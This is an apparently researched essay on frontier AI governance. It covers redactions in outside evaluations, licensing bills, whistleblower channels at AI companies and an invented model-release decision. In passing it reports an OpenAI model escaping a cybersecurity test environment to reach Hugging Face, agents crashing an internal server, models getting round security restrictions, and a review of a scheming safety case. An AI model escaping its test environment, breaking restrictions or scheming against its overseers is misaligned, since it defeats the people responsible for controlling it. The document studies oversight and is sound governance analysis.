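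The lack of back-checks may be the easiest gap to close. METR checks what Anthropic says about itself, but nobody regularly repeats METR's work. Sampling a fifth of the reviews would be a weak safeguard, because there are only a few each year. A second team could instead recheck randomly chosen claims within every major review, such as the claim that the company's monitors covered all of its internal use of a model. OpenAI has several evaluators, which could help with this, but at the moment they mostly study different things.

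### Secrets and redactions

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help people misuse its models, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. Both are reasonable. A public report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards could help someone make a weapon, and a rival could use a good description of Anthropic's training methods to build more powerful models sooner.

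Redactions to an outside review can remove most of the evidence a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence. But it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. A reader who saw it might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

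Earlier work did not always need so much redaction. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions left out nothing important to the conclusions except where noted explicitly. The November assessment examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which is what a competitor would most like to know. Redactions may therefore be heaviest on one of the subjects the public has most reason to care about.

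A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied a week later that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Her answer was candid, but it leaves Parliament relying on a reviewer Anthropic chose and on evidence only Anthropic can release.

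OpenAI's terms limit some of these problems and create others. The company may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee's remark can still lead Apollo to evidence, but the need for confirmation makes the review a poor substitute for whistleblowing.

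Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks could arise from such models before the public knows they exist. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so someone above the company's executives will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. This is better than letting the managers under review have the last word, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

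Some critics think that access for a few evaluators is the wrong goal. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. She worries that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. METR has no equivalent of the legal limit that an auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with, so it has to interpret ambiguous evidence.

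Cotra is right that more of the evidence should be public, and outside researchers might find mistakes that METR missed. But some evidence will have to stay secret for good reasons, and an independent reader of it is much better than none. A company could let someone with no stake in its success decide disputed redactions, or let a government body read the full report in confidence. METR and Transluce may already disclose when redactions affect their conclusions, so readers would know which disputes to ask about.

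### The dispute over licensing

All of these arrangements are voluntary, but two proposals in the US Congress would create legal rules for evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic then circulated its own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under Anthropic's draft. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The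 risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the company's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He objected that it set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, incident reporting and public disclosure.

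An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company later conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The 72-hour rule is a good idea because it would get the most urgent warnings to someone outside the company whether or not the company agreed.

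Evidence from Gujarat supports Bullock's prediction. Auditors there competed on price until a report could cost less than taking the measurements it was supposed to contain, and many of the auditors with the best reputations cut back or quit. The case also shows that a ban on paying for results is not enough, because a client can pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds and still hire someone else the next year.

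But the experiment also shows the limits of licensing. Gujarat's auditors already had to be certified, yet 29% of their audits gave a false reading. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient licensed one.

A law closer to the Gujarat experiment would charge AI companies a fee, pay evaluators from a common fund and let a public body assign them. It would also pay a second team to recheck part of the work. The main difficulty is that very few organisations can do these assessments, and some of them already work with several of the companies. With only three or four candidates, choosing among them by lottery would amount to taking turns. This would still prevent a company from dropping a reviewer who had annoyed it, and steady public funding might persuade more people to enter the field.

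Someone would also have to act on the findings. The Gujarat plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them if it received accurate readings. If the Commerce Department could block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophe in court, a company might not much fear an honest report of a serious but still uncertain danger.

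## How staff can dissent inside frontier AI companies

Employees of an AI company often see a danger before any outside evaluator does, and they can object while a decision is still open. The leading companies now let staff report safety problems anonymously, and some promise to investigate breaches of their own safety rules. But an employee who thinks a decision is reckless but within the rules can usually only tell management, and American law gives them little protection.

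### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known dispute inside an AI company began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four kept a seat on the board.

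The four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had more power than a dissent channel gives anyone, since they could change a decision without persuading a superior. But Altman returned within days, because the directors had not persuaded the staff, whose cooperation they needed. They may have had good reasons for removing him. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm's review found in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had led to the removal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

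The staff letter is also hard to interpret. Many employees surely signed because they thought the board was wrong, but everyone who signed did so alongside nearly all their colleagues, while the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Asch's experiments suggest that some people will go along with a majority even when they privately disagree. The letter showed that the board could not run the company without Altman, but it did not show how many employees had doubts about him.

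### Silence agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. The company backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

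In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower payments and could penalise them for taking concerns to federal regulators (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that such agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

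In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, eleven signers were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let people report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and other suitable bodies, to encourage open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

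OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. But when OpenAI announced its revised policy, it repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026). Someone in Kokotajlo's position would therefore be better off today, but an employee who wants to show the public evidence of a danger that breaks no law could still be in serious trouble.

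### Reporting routes at four companies

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main ways for staff to raise concerns. Staff can raise an emergency alert about potentially harmful uses of the company's services, suggest safety improvements in a general forum, or anonymously report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

The third route is a process for resolving staff reports. Under the July 2026 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic must promptly investigate a report, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. Staff can send the report to the officer responsible for the policy or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the officer's own conduct is in question, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could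 not substantiate. The policy sets no deadline more precise than "promptly" and provides no appeal.

This route also covers only breaches of the policy. When Anthropic published its procedure, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that other misconduct fell under separate policies that were not yet public. AIWI also found that the procedure seemed open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

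An employee who thinks Anthropic has followed its policy but misjudged a danger has a weaker way to object. The company asks staff for criticism of its risk reports, which explain why it considers its models safe enough. The chief executive and the responsible officer receive this criticism and make the final decision, then send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. This is a fairly good reporting mechanism because executives cannot keep the criticism from the people above them, but the board normally sees it only after the executives have approved the report.

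OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. The company has a resolution mechanism for misconduct, which includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking its AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, makes sure the team handling it has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also contact people 30 to 45 days after some investigations to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them.

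Someone at OpenAI with a safety concern can take it to the Compliance team, openly or through an anonymous hotline. Compliance consults experts and checks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Compliance can then pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It will tell people who report anonymously when the review ends, but sets no deadline. This reporting mechanism could catch a team that was about to launch a product without telling senior leaders about a danger, but it would do little good if those leaders had heard the objection and dismissed it for bad reasons.

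OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. Under this division, a deliberate breach would count as misconduct and get an investigator, but an accidental one might get only the lighter review, even though a hurried team can easily skip a test by mistake.

Google DeepMind publishes less detail. In survey answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said that Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies cover safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements about what its AI can do. Staff can report anonymously, and the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without asking permission.

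These answers are encouraging, but they describe internal policies that outsiders cannot read, so it is hard to check what the policies cover. For example, OpenAI was asked whether it protects people who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. It chose the option for full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

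xAI, which makes the Grok models, had the least in place of the four when it answered the survey in 2025. Its policy was private and covered only breaches of the law. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to hide who they were, and it protected outside disclosures only to a competent regulator. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing.

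| Company | A reported breach of the rules | A decision that seems dangerous but breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Resolution, for breaches of its scaling policy | Reporting, through feedback on risk reports |
| OpenAI | Resolution, for illegal conduct and intentional breaches of policy | Reporting, through Compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Probably resolution, by its own account | Covered, but with no published duty to rule |
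| xAI (2025) | Possibly resolution, for breaches of law only | Not covered |

Nobody outside these companies knows how well the routes work. None of the four policies or survey answers says how many reports were made, how long they took or what changed as a result. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. That is plausible, but the group is campaigning for change and gives no percentage.

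### The law in California and Europe

California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to let certain employees anonymously report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The company must give whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

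The California channel requires more than the State Department's, because the company has to keep reporting on its response. It is still only a way to report concerns, since the law sets no deadline for a decision and does not say who must make one. But it may require OpenAI to do more than its own policy describes, because the law calls for monthly updates on an investigation, while OpenAI says its review is not a formal investigation.

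SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing these employees for reporting the same information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This rule is valuable because a manager can nearly always give another reason for dismissing someone.

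The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

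Other employees in California have an older protection for reporting violations of the law. It has become more useful since SB 53, because a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that any California employee can therefore report such a failure to the government or to a suitable colleague. Awkwardly, this gives staff less to report at a company with a vague framework than at one that makes precise promises.

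Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to let staff challenge risk decisions and not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks to the authorities. The European AI Office, which oversees these models, has an online tool for such reports. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that employees with contracts under EU law would gain enforceable protection against retaliation in August 2026 through the EU's whistleblower directive.

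European staff may also have some protection if they go to the press. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the circumstances, which include when the company or an authority has failed to act in time, when the employee reasonably sees an imminent danger to the public, and when reporting to an authority might lead to reprisals or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI's staff in California have no equivalent list. But the European protection concerns potential breaches of EU law, so someone who merely disagrees with a decision may not qualify there either.

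### The stalled federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. People punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court for reinstatement and double back pay, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

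Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current law with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Federal law already protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, so the bill would mostly extend a familiar rule to private companies.

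The bill has support from both parties and from 22 whistleblower and AI groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But by June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress tries to pass every year. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The amendment would still have to be in the final text that both chambers agree on.

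Congress is also considering wider AI bills. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious ones, none of which would override stronger state laws. California's protections should therefore survive if one of them passes.

### Lawful decisions that seem unwise

Suppose a company has followed its safety framework and wants to release a model next week. An engineer thinks the tests were too easy and wants two more months of testing, but has no evidence of a crime, a broken promise or a specific danger. Neither California's law nor the federal bill would clearly protect this objection, although the company may need to hear it. The same is true of objections that a safety team is too small, that a risk threshold is too high or that competition is making executives careless.

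OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Outsiders can't rule it out either. California's rule on the burden of proof would have been useful here, but it probably doesn't apply, because an objection to an ordinary product launch is unlikely to count as a concern about catastrophic risk.

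Protecting every disagreement by law would be difficult, because a company must be able to replace a manager who refuses to carry out its strategy, and a court is badly placed to judge whether two more months of testing were necessary. But a company could promise a written answer to every serious objection and still keep its right to decide, and the nuclear regulator already does something more demanding.

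The laws also do little to protect people who warn the public. In its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI proposes that the federal bill protect public disclosure if other routes have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. This resembles the European rule. It seems a reasonable compromise because it gives the company or the government a chance to act first in all but the most urgent cases.

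### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The threat of leaving can make a complaint more effective, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. But people who leave can no longer object in meetings, and those who care most about a problem may leave first.

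A hypothetical company has 100 people working on safety, 20 of whom doubt the leaders' approach. Over a year, half of the doubters and a tenth of the others leave, so 10 doubters remain among 82 people. If the company picks five of them at random to review a model, the chance that the group includes at least one doubter falls from 68% to 49%, even though nobody has changed their mind or silenced a colleague. This matters because a single dissenter made such a difference in the experiments by Asch and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Hiring could restore the balance, but people with the same doubts may not apply to a company that others have just left in protest.

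Several prominent people have left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, including some of the founders of Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. Moves like this can make views within each company more uniform while making the industry more varied. The person who leaves also gains some influence from outside, as a competitor or a public critic. That influence may well be more useful than staying and being ignored, but it does not help the next review group at the old company.

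Hirschman thought loyalty could delay people's departure and so give them more time to bring about change by speaking up. But loyalty can also keep people quiet if they regard criticism as disloyal. A company that wants to keep its dissenters therefore has to give them some reason to think staying and arguing will achieve something.

### Equity, secrecy and a shared mission

Staff at frontier AI companies can lose a lot of money by resigning or objecting. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work on an at-will basis, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that those it dismisses could lose lucrative future payouts. These sums can be much larger than what a diplomat risks by angering an ambassador. Equity can also discourage objections from people whom nobody has threatened, because delaying a release may reduce the value of their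 shares. Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune, but a system that depends on such people will miss many sound objections.

Internal policies against retaliation offer limited reassurance. OpenAI prohibits retaliation, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a hostile manager could disguise a reprisal as a poor rating, as diplomats also fear. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no legally enforceable rights. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because if 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up about 95% of cases even if both routes were equally risky.

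Secrecy limits who can make a sound objection. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because, it says, the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. Two hundred is still far more readers than any outside review involves. But staff who cannot see the evidence will find it harder to challenge the conclusion, and confidentiality stops them from asking a knowledgeable friend outside the company whether their worry makes sense.

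A shared mission may be the hardest of these pressures to notice. Many people join these companies because they believe that AI is dangerous and that their employer will handle it more responsibly than its rivals. Their concern about safety should make them good critics, but they can answer almost any objection by saying that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. This fits Janis's view that loyal members mostly stop having doubts rather than hide them.

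At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer cannot approve a risk report alone if the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that competitors are creating similar risks anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. This rule does not guarantee that anyone will challenge the argument, but it stops the executives from relying on it without someone else's consent.

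### The companies' case for open debate

In its policy, OpenAI argues that staff can often deal with safety concerns best in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because understanding a concern takes a lot of context. It offers Compliance as an additional route for people who feel uncomfortable speaking up or think an issue needs more attention. OpenAI also asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

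A company whose staff really do argue openly may seldom need its formal dissent channel. The engineers who built a model can often settle a question about it in an afternoon, whereas dissents at the nuclear regulator used to take most of a year to resolve. Staff who object in a planning meeting can change a decision before anyone has committed to it, and they don't have to formally accuse a colleague.

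Open debate depends on leaders who want to hear criticism, so it is least reliable when they don't, which is when a formal channel would be most useful. Meetings also leave no dependable record of who objected and why. The 2023 board crisis at OpenAI is a warning, because nearly everyone at the company publicly took the same side within a few days. A formal channel adds little burden when ordinary discussion works, and it gives staff another way to object when it doesn't.

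The companies have a weaker case when they resist legal protection for whistleblowers. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly endorsed California's SB 53. The worry is legitimate if employees can take documents to the press, but much less convincing if they report to a public authority. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing them on.

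From January 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees. If there are few reports, it will be unclear whether employees had few concerns or were reluctant to raise them, unless the companies also survey their staff anonymously and publish the answers. The same ambiguity arises when few messages are sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel.

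## Applying the remedies to a decision to release an AI model

In this invented case, an AI company has trained a model that can work alone for hours on office and programming tasks. Its five top executives have three weeks to decide whether to release it. They have worked together for years, all want to release it, and expect a rival to launch a similar model next month.

The safety evidence is in dispute. The company's testers gave the model 300 long tasks and never saw it get round a security restriction. The head of safety finds this reassuring, but two engineers don't. If the model broke a restriction in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 independent runs would be

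0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So the engineers can't confidently rule out a breach rate of just under 1% from this test. If customers gave the model a million long tasks a day, that rate could mean nearly 10,000 breaches daily. The engineers also suspect that the test tasks were easier than real work. They have told their manager, but the executives haven't heard their concern.

### Where critics could step in

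AI companies have begun to set out their reasons for going ahead in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Critics can then challenge a particular claim instead of a general feeling that the model is ready. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a future goal.

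In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI must review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before each move, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model that employees use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The invented company should therefore have gone through a smaller version of this process before its staff began using the model.

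People can make important choices without recognizing them as decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. A release review would have come too late to prevent this, but a company could require someone outside the team to approve restarting a test after such an incident.

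### Fitting the remedies into three weeks

The executives have 15 working days. The table gives rough, invented estimates of what each remedy would take.

| Remedy | Working days | Work involved | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | 1 | 4 person-days (eight people for half a day) | Chief executive |
| Search for staff who disagree | 1–2 | 6 person-days (15 minutes from each of 120 people, and two days to read the answers) | Chief executive |
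| Decision red team | 3–10 | 32 person-days (four people for eight days) | Chief executive and head of security |
| Written non-concurrence | 1–14 | 8 person-days (two objections, each taking two days to write and two to answer) | All five executives |
| Outside review | 3–12 | 30 person-days (three people for ten days) | Board, company and reviewer |

The total is 80 person-days. Even at $5,000 a day, that is $400,000, which is very little for a company of this kind.

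The executives should hold the premortem before they tell one another what they prefer. Since teams often list risks and then keep their plans, the executives should also agree at this meeting on what would make them delay the release. They might decide to run 3,000 more long tasks and wait if the model breaks a restriction in any of them. If there were no breaches, they could be fairly confident that the breach rate was below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 breaches a day, and they would have to decide whether to accept that.

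After a few launches, people will probably start copying the previous list of risks. To prevent this, the executives could invite people from outside the project and, for each serious risk, either assign an owner or sign a statement accepting it. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A premortem would be a good way to find those conditions.

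The company could search for dissenters with an anonymous poll that asks staff whether they would release the model on the planned date and what the executives may not know. The two engineers could use it to bypass their manager. The company could then invite anyone with serious doubts to come forward, put one of the engineers on the red team and let the other speak to the executives directly. This would give the group a real dissenter as well as assigned critics. But people will stop answering if nobody responds, and a manager can make the exercise pointless by picking the mildest critic to speak. The chief executive should therefore send all staff a summary of the doubts and the replies to them.

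The red team's job is to attack the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is a public example. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would take the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth, such as the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This case weakens the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, which no test of the model's stealth could have done. Because the failure was an accident, it doesn't show that a model could carry out sabotage unnoticed.

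That review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. The hypothetical red team has less than half as much time, so it should concentrate on the claim about long tasks. It could also skip the formal weighing of evidence, since the DeepMind reviewers found the exercise instructive but did not find its results directly useful.

The team should give the executives a list of specific objections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains such a list for a company called RobotCorp, recording which part of the safety case each objection challenges and whether anyone has resolved it. One unresolved objection is that nobody has explained where the case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from. Such objections show the executives which doubts they would be accepting by releasing the model, though an unresolved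 objection doesn't mean that the case fails.

A red team can easily spend its time correcting the wording of a document that nobody uses. The DeepMind reviewers could not tell whether the company had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The executives should confirm at the start that they will base their decision on the document the team will attack. The team's members also need to know that their next promotion doesn't depend on the executive whose plan they criticise.

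Written non-concurrence would have to work faster than at the nuclear regulator, whose new goal of 11 to 15 business days would take most or all of the three weeks. Staff should be able to object from the first draft of the safety case, and an executive should have to answer within three days and before release. Executives could give stock replies, but doing so would be more embarrassing if the objector could add a short response and the whole exchange went to the board.

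A ten-day outside review can find real problems if its subject is narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

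The invented company could not arrange such a review from scratch in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access, security, independence and legal protection in advance. The reviewer should also report to the board on a fixed date, in this case three working days before the decision. Otherwise the company could narrow the reviewer's questions a little each time, or receive the report after the launch, and still say it had an outside review.

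### How many flawed plans a critic stops

A simple calculation shows what a company might gain from a critic. Suppose it considers 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed. The critic objects to half of the flawed plans and a fifth of the sound ones. The executives hear 80% of these objections and act on 30% of those they hear, without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. This gives

flawed plans stopped: 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2

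sound plans delayed: 90 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 4.3.

The other 8.8 flawed plans go ahead. The critic never objected to 5 of them, the objection to 1 did not reach the executives, and the executives heard objections to the remaining 2.8 but did not act on them. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the process at a time.

| Change | Flawed plans stopped | Sound plans delayed | Sound plans delayed for each flawed one stopped |
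|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| All objections reach the executives | 1.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Executives act on 60% of objections | 2.4 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Critic objects to 70% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Executives act on 60% of right objections and 15% of wrong ones | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Doubling the share of objections that executives act on doubles both the benefit and the downside. As long as executives can't tell which objections are right, only a better-informed critic improves the ratio of benefit to downside. This is the main reason to give the red team full access. The last row suggests that investigating objections can help just as much, which is a reason to require a written answer to each one.

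A poor ratio of useful to needless delays may still be acceptable. If a needless delay costs $100 million, this critic is worth having when a flawed release costs more than about $360 million on average. Acting on twice as many objections is then also worthwhile, even though it delays twice as many sound plans.

### Internal audit

All of these procedures could decay without anyone at the top noticing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, argues that AI companies need internal auditors, who check how a company manages its risks and report to the board. None of the leading developers seemed to have any at the time. The paper does not specify how to set up such a team or what it would do from day to day.

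Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's governance, including its release reviews and who can override them. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer.

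The invented company's auditors therefore don't need to repeat the red team's tests. They could choose a past release and check whether each objection was answered before launch, whether the red team received the records it asked for, and what happened with the risks identified in the premortem. This might take a few days. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit of one release would miss about two out of three. It would be better to audit every release, or to pick releases at random without notice.

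An auditor could confirm that every objection received a reply on time without noticing that the replies were worthless. Someone with technical knowledge should therefore read some of the replies. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining a chief auditor inside the company with specialists from outside. This arrangement could provide the technical knowledge without giving the outsiders access to everything.

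### Competition, secrecy and the chief executive

Most of the work in the invented case can go on while the company prepares the launch, though the executives may say that competition leaves them no time. The delay comes mainly from acting on an objection. OpenAI has accepted such delays. Zico Kolter, who chairs its board-level Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as 日本時事新聞 reports. But it did so after a research model had reached the internet, and waiting is harder when the reason is less obvious, such as two engineers' suspicion of a problem.

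A rival's launch can still be a reason to change a plan. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Executives who cite competition should have to produce evidence that would meet these conditions, which a rumour about next month's launch would not.

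The invented company could also compromise between delay and full release by launching on time for short tasks and holding back long ones until it has finished the 3,000 extra runs. This would lose some sales but deal with the engineers' main worry. A red team that looks for such compromises will probably have more influence than one that can only recommend stopping.

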